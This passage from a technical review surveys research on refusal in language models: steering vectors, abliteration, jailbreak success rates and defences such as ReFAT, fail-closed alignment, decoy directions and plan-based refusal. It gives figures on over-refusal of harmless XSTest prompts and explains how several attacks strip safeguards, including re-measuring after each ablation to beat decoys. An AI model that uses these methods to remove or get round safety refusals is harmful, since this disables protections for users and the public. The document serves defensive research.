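Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input x, the original matrix writes Wx, and the edited one writes Wx + α(w̄·x)s, where w̄·x is the average of the numbers in Wx. For example, if a layer would have written (2, 4, 0), s is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α is 0.5, then the average is 2. The edit adds 0.5 × 2 × s, so the layer writes (2.6, 4.8, 0). The push therefore varies with the input, and it would point away from refusal if the average were negative. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the method has to be judged by its results.

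Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine safety-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for six of them, before and after the edit. The jailbreaks come from the WildJailbreak collection, and the ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

| Model | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks | Ordinary instructions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 98.4% → 99.8% | 42.3% → 8.2% | 99.4% → 99.0% |
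| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 14.8% → 1.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 91.8% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 90.7% → 36.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9% → 100% | 81.2% → 43.9% | 100% → 99.4% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 89.4% → 44.6% | 99.6% → 97.7% |

Again, a model's replies to plain requests are a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. Unedited Qwen2.5-14B replied safely to almost all the plain requests, but most of the jailbreaks succeeded against it. The edit substantially reduced the jailbreak success rate in every model, but the rate stayed above 35% in Yi and all the Qwen models.

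The models lost little ability. Most benchmark scores moved by less than a point, and the largest drop was 4.4 points, on a reading test in the smallest model. TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine models, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Arditi and colleagues had seen these scores fall in every model when they removed the refusal direction, so changes to this direction seem to affect how models answer the questions, and can raise or lower their scores.

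The effect on over-refusal is less clear, because ordinary instructions are the easiest test of it. "List three fruits" is far below the threshold for refusal, just as a plain harmful request is far above it. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are closer to the threshold, and the study reports no results for them. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards refusal, these were the requests it wrongly refused more often.

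Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four models from the Dolphin series, whose developer had trained them to comply. These models refuse too rarely to give a clear refusal direction, so the researchers computed it using a system prompt that told the models to refuse harmful requests, then removed the prompt. In Dolphin's version of Llama-3.1-8B, the edit raised the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests from 65.8% to 100%. Without the temporary system prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe.

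Even the version that replied safely to every plain request stayed easy to jailbreak. On one set of well-known jailbreaks, the success rate fell only from 90.3% to 82.3%. The edit apparently made the model refuse plain requests but gave it little protection against disguised ones.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Steering that is always on affects every request, including harmless ones. Conditional steering is meant to avoid this by acting only on some requests. In the CAST method, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the software compares the model's activation with a condition vector that represents a kind of request, such as hate speech. If the two match closely enough, the software adds a second vector that makes the model refuse.

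O'Brien and colleagues applied the same idea to their clamped refusal feature. They switched the clamp on only for prompts that a separate safety classifier flagged. This avoided much of the damage to accuracy and to the model's handling of harmless requests, but the classifier missed some unsafe prompts, so the model refused fewer of them than under a constant clamp.

The quality of the trigger therefore limits how much safety the method can add. A trigger that fires too often steers the model toward refusing harmless prompts, as CAST's did in Luo and colleagues' tests. Even when the trigger fires on a jailbreak, the steering may be too weak to stop it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* used a probe once per prompt to determine whether to amplify the refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba for the whole reply. This cut the success rate of persona roleplay attacks by more than half,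 to 30%. A second direction helped against roleplay but not against other attacks.

Other methods steer more strongly the more harmful a prompt appears, instead of only switching steering on or off. AdaSteer, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes it, sets the strength using both a harmfulness and a refusal direction. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns an adjustment that depends on the activation and is constrained to stay close to zero for harmless prompts. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a similar adjustment on simulated jailbreak activations, without needing real jailbreaks. It reduced the success of six families of attack, but attacks optimised against the steered model succeeded more often than those that weren't. Most of the gains in this area were measured on fixed collections of jailbreaks, so they probably overstate the protection against attackers who adapt to the defence.

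### Why resistance changes

The simplest explanation is that steering shrinks the margin between the refusal signal and the threshold below which the model complies. Jailbreaks lower the signal, by up to 83% in the six attacks that *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured, and steering against refusal lowers it further. Together they can push it below the threshold when neither would alone. This fits the larger effects under jailbreaks and the strong correlation that Li and colleagues found. Xiong and colleagues also found that both of their vectors changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a reply usually turns into a refusal or an answer. But if the margin depended on the refusal direction alone, removing that direction from a steering vector should have removed nearly all of the effect, and it didn't. The explanation works only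 if the margin depends on several directions, which would agree with Wollschläger and colleagues' results.

Goyal and Daumé favour entangled representations as the explanation. If the model represents a jailbroken request much like a harmless one, a vector that makes it answer the harmless request will also make it answer the jailbroken one. Partial orthogonalisation, the method designed to separate over-refusal from justified refusal, still lost 9 to 25 points under jailbreaks. Li and Kasneci separated the intended effect from most of the harm for traits such as power-seeking, so entanglement can't be a general rule. It may still hold for over-refusal, where the intended effect and the harm both consist of refusing less.

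Xiong and colleagues reduced activations from a late layer of Llama-3-8B to two dimensions. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a boundary, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. On plain harmful requests scored by the same judge, however, compliance steering cut refusals from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering cut them only to 83%. Such different effects from similar movement suggest that crossing the boundary did not cause the compliance.

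A third possibility is that any large enough change to a model's activations disrupts it, and that refusal is fragile. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to models' activations and reported that harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The later conference version gives a range of 1–13% and finds that SAE features for harmless concepts can do comparable damage. Overlap with the refusal direction is unlikely to explain the effect of random directions, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of less than 0.02 with any given one.

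General disturbance could account for some of the JSON result and for the effect that remains after researchers remove the overlap. It doesn't explain why vectors that point towards refusal make models harder to jailbreak, or why some traits change attack success by 50 points or more. Steering with random vectors of the same length under the same jailbreaks would show how much of each result comes from disturbance alone.

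Some of the problem may not be specific to refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered the same four models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models did so more often, and without a passage they answered about as accurately as before. But when the passage was irrelevant, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points with every method. As with over-refusal, the researchers had fitted the vectors to one kind of input, and the damage appeared on another. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers attack the steered model itself before release, and again whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers where it acts.

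## Training refusal that does not depend on one hidden signal

Steering adjusts a refusal signal that training has already produced. Developers can instead change the training so that a model keeps refusing even when one signal fails. Some methods teach the model several ways to refuse or disguise the one it has, while others train it to write down its decision before it answers. These methods can make the signal more faithful, meaning that it matches what the model then does. They can also make refusal harder to remove, or they may only make the signal harder to find.

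### Practising refusal without the direction

Developers have long trained models against jailbreaks by searching for successful ones and teaching the model to refuse them, which takes a lot of computing. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) proposed ReFAT, a method that avoids this search. They argued that very different jailbreaks succeed by removing the same refusal signal. To simulate these jailbreaks, they ablated that signal, the refusal direction, during training and taught the model to refuse anyway. They reported that this made three models more robust with much less computing.

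Later tests were less favourable. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, attacked a released ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. The training protected this model against ablation of the refusal direction, the kind of attack it had simulated. Ablation produced harmful answers to 4.4% of requests, compared with 85.1% in the ordinary model. But the training gave almost no protection against a broader attack, an automated search for weight edits that remove refusal, which reached 85.3%, compared with 88.7% in the ordinary model. The ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 94.8%.

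*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. ReFAT scored below the undefended model in five of the eight on an overall measure that combines resistance to attack, quality of replies and retained knowledge. However, the paper was promoting a rival method and used its own retrained versions of ReFAT, with default settings. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* left ReFAT out of its comparison because it could not reliably reproduce the method's published results, so some of the poor scores in *INSEP* may come from faulty reproductions of ReFAT.

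### Fail-closed alignment, step by step

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it defaults to the safe state when a part breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* argues that ordinary refusal is fail-open, because a model complies once a single signal has gone. Its remedy is to make the model learn to refuse over and over, each time without the directions it relied on before. Each round has four steps:

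1. The researchers search for a direction that currently controls refusal, using the gradient-descent method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. They add it to the directions from earlier rounds and ablate all of them, at every layer and token, whenever the model processes a harmful request.
3. With the ablation on, they train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests, using refusals that the original model wrote.
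4. With the ablation off, they train it on 4,700 harmless requests to keep its word probabilities close to the original model's. These include 200 XSTest requests, to discourage it from refusing whatever sounds dangerous.

Suppose that an activation is (8, 4, 1) and that refusal depends on the first number. The first round removes that number and leaves (0, 4, 1), so the model has to base its refusals on something else, perhaps the second number. The next round removes both and leaves (0, 0, 1). For directions that don't line up with single numbers, the ablation becomes

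h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that together span all the directions found so far.

The third and fourth steps run together, and training minimises

refusal loss on harmful requests + λ × departure from the original model on harmless ones

The researchers set λ to 1. When they set it to 0 in Gemma-2-2B, which removed the check on harmless requests, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless test prompts. After ten rounds, they kept the version that best resisted attacks on a separate set of 50 harmful requests.

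Keeping every earlier direction disabled matters. In a control experiment on Llama-3-8B, the researchers ablated only the newest direction in each round. The model still learned several directions that could each trigger refusals when added, but when the researchers ablated all ten together, harmful answers rose from 0% to 97%. With the full method, they rose only to 1%. A model can therefore have several directions that each trigger refusal and still have no working backup when all of them are ablated.

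### What the redundancy buys and costs

The table shows five models before and after training. Attack success is averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, and general accuracy over six standard tests.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless XSTest requests answered | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
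| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

The researchers optimised three of the six jailbreaks directly against each trained model. The main weakness was to an attack that scrambles word order, which still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma-2-9B, down from 82%.

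The models lost little general ability but refused more harmless requests. On average, they refused about 8% of the XSTest requests before training and 20% after. The test used only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points. The training had also included other XSTest requests, so over-refusal could be worse on a test less similar to the training data.

Latent adversarial training, a competing method that trains a model to resist harmful changes to its activations, had an average attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for fail-closed alignment. That difference could be due to chance. Fail-closed alignment had a clearer advantage on harmless requests. Models trained with it answered 88.5% of them, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training, averaged over XSTest and ordinary instructions.

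The researchers searched four of the finished models again for a refusal direction and ablated it. Three of the models then gave harmful answers to 0–1.5% of requests, and Llama-3-8B did so for up to 17%. The same kind of ablation had produced harmful answers to 44–93% of requests in the original models, so refusal is now much harder to remove by ablating a single direction. The researchers did not try the stronger attack of repeatedly searching the finished models for further directions.

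Some of the protection may come from making refusal harder to find. In Llama-3-8B, the directions from the last five rounds were barely active on harmful requests. The researchers suggest that later rounds taught the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that a search for directions misses.

Having several refusal directions doesn't make any one of them a more reliable sign of whether a model will refuse. Jailbreaks weakened each of the first five directions in Llama-3-8B by 10% to 58%, and different attacks weakened different directions most. The model could still refuse because other directions stayed active, so a monitor that reads only one could show a weak signal just before a refusal.

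Forcing the reply to open with words of agreement remains a problem. Across the five models, fail-closed alignment cut this attack's success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the trained Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers 83.5–87.5% of the time. Kwon found that such openings work largely through ordinary text prediction, which extra refusal directions may do little to counter.

### Longer refusals

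Most refusals are short and alike, which could be why a single direction captures them so well. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to spread the signal out by changing how refusals are written. ("Abliteration" commonly means permanently removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.) They had GPT-4o write refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal contained a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and two small Qwen2.5 models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

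After the refusal direction was removed, the fine-tuned models still refused 91–97% of harmful requests, while the ordinary versions refused 14–21%. Removing it also damaged the fine-tuned models more. The fine-tuned Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and 11% of its replies became incoherent. The ordinary Llama-2's score fell by less than a point, and all its replies stayed coherent. Fine-tuning thus seems to have made refusal more entangled with the model's other functions.

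Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the result by the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which shrank less in the fine-tuned models. Distance alone can't account for the difference in refusal, because after the removal it was still larger in the ordinary Llama-2 (83.3) than in the fine-tuned one (61.0), although the ordinary model refused far less.

Another possible explanation is that the model may not need a strong refusal signal before its first word, because a long refusal opens with a neutral overview, much as a helpful answer might. The researchers computed their directions from the prompt, before the reply begins, and could have missed a signal that forms later. If so, the training mainly made refusal harder to find rather than harder to remove. They also had no comparison model trained on short refusals to the same requests, so some of the effect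 may come from the extra safety examples. They did not measure over-refusal and tested only this kind of attack.

### A decoy for the attacker

Muhamed and colleagues propose Decoy Direction Optimization, which leaves the refusal mechanism in place and corrupts the attacker's measurement of it. The method rewrites a few MLP neurons that otherwise contribute little. When a request raises the refusal signal, these neurons add a large vector at right angles to that signal. The vector's size grows roughly with the square of the signal, so it is much larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

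Suppose that harmful and harmless activations differ by (3, 0), and that the first number controls refusal. With a decoy of 30 in the second number, the difference becomes (3, 30). An attacker who computes it gets a direction almost perpendicular to refusal, with an overlap of

refusal part / total length = 3 / √(3² + 30²) ≈ 0.10

Ablating this direction from a pure refusal signal of (3, 0) would remove only about 1% of it, but ablating it from (3, 30), an activation that also contains the decoy, leaves nothing. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on the overlap, but this does not by itself guarantee that refusal survives, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments. They simulated the attack and adjusted the decoys until the ablation changed the model's output as little as possible. Random decoys barely worked, leaving attack success at 72.3%.

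The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with optimised decoys.

| Test | Ordinary model | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after ablation | 85.1% | 1.8% |
| Harmful answers after an automated search for weight edits | 88.7% | 18.0% |
| Jailbreaks with optimised strings that succeeded | 27.7% | 1.7% |
| Jailbreaks by automated rewording that succeeded | 55.1% | 37.5% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 94.8% | 91.6% |
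| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.1% | 66.8% |

Decoys also kept the rate of harmful answers after ablation below 10% in models from five other families. Each optimisation run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, though finding good settings takes several runs.

The protection weakens when an attacker measures again after each ablation. Over eight rounds, attack success reached 65%, even against a version with more varied decoys. Under the same attack, success was 58–75% against three other defences, including ReFAT. The decoys therefore mostly make refusal harder to find. They are also designed so that the most visible signal, the largest difference between harmful and harmless activations, no longer controls refusal. A detector could still use that difference, since it appears mainly on harmful requests.

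The tests assume that the attacker has only the protected model and doesn't retrain it. Decoys would not protect a model whose original weights are already public, because an attacker could start from those.

Other researchers have also tried to hide the signal. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and edits later layers to read them correctly. With the defence, refusal scores after ablation were only 2.2 points higher in Llama-3-8B, and 14.7 points higher in Gemma-2-9B, where the method reduced general ability more. When Brugere and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, attacks produced almost no harmful answers, but the model gave direct answers only 17% of the time.

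INSEP, their own method, trains a model to make harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction. If p is an activation's strength along that direction, the training reduces

(average p for harmful − average p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

while preserving the model's usual refusals and answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average harm score after ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the protected model. The method could also get in the way of developers, because a probe that relies on this direction would find less to read.

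Defences against ablation may offer little protection against someone who retrains the model. Brugere and colleagues applied 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning to Llama-3.2-1B and to versions of it with seven defences, including INSEP and ReFAT. The undefended model then had a harm score of 0.73, and the defended versions scored between 0.71 and 0.79. The comparison did not include fail-closed alignment, long refusals or decoys.

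### Writing the decision down

A developer can train the model to state its decision in text instead of protecting a hidden signal. A 2024 method called refusal tokens does this with a single extra token, which gives the decision but not the reason for it. Each training reply begins with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers, so the model learns to choose a token first and then write a matching reply. The developer can read the probability of the refusal token and adjust how often the model refuses by changing the threshold that probability must reach.

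*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) makes the model write a short plan instead. The plan labels the request as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract hidden instructions, and commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting. It can also list constraints on the reply. Software records the plan and removes it before the user sees the answer.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen models on examples with plans, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on both the plan and the answer:

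| Plan | Answer | Base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2 |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0 |
| Badly formatted | Either | 0 |

The model therefore earns the full reward only when it identifies the request correctly and then gives a safe answer. If it labels a harmless question a jailbreak and refuses it, it loses half a point, which discourages it from refusing everything. But when the plan is wrong, an unsafe answer scores higher than a safe one, even though Jampani and colleagues meant unsafe answers to rank lowest. Additional rewards for safety, helpfulness and formatting may make up for this.

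### How often plan and answer disagree

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-3B, with 300 harmful requests, 300 harmless ones and 300 attempts to extract hidden instructions. The ordinary reward in the table is the sum of separate scores for the plan and the answer.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Plan and answer disagreed | Badly formatted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
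| None | 63.0% | 1.0% | No plan | No plan |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 26.7% | 10.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Then ordinary reward | 24.0% | 11.0% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Then plan-dependent reward | 11.6% | 2.0% | 19.9% | 17.2% |

The plan-dependent reward made the model safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. With reinforcement learning on answers alone, without a plan, 20.5% of harmful requests succeeded and the model refused 15.6% of harmless ones, so the gain doesn't come just from more training.

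It is less clear that the model became better at following its plans, because better formatting could explain most of the drop in disagreement. Disagreement fell by 18 percentage points, and the share of badly formatted plans fell by 19. If every badly formatted plan counted as a disagreement, the model would have followed about 97% of its valid plans both before and after the reinforcement learning. That assumption can't be exactly right, because under the ordinary reward there were slightly fewer disagreements than badly formatted plans. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, where about 98% of plans were already valid after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning lowered disagreement only from 15.0% to 13.6%.

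Even perfect agreement between the plan and the answer would not show that the plan controls the answer, since both could follow from an earlier decision. Researchers could test this by replacing the plan and checking whether the answer changes, much as Yang, Meier and colleagues did with written reasoning. Jampani and colleagues report no such test and don't claim that the plan is faithful in this causal sense. AuditPlan makes the decision easier to find, which helps with debugging. But it may not make refusal harder to remove, because anyone who can write the start of the model's reply could also write a plan to comply.

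Software can enforce a plan even if the model doesn't reliably follow it. Jampani and colleagues describe an optional check that substitutes a standard refusal when the plan is to refuse but the model doesn't. The check can't help when the plan is wrong about the request. After the plan-dependent training, the 3-billion-parameter model still failed to give the correct label for 28% of requests.
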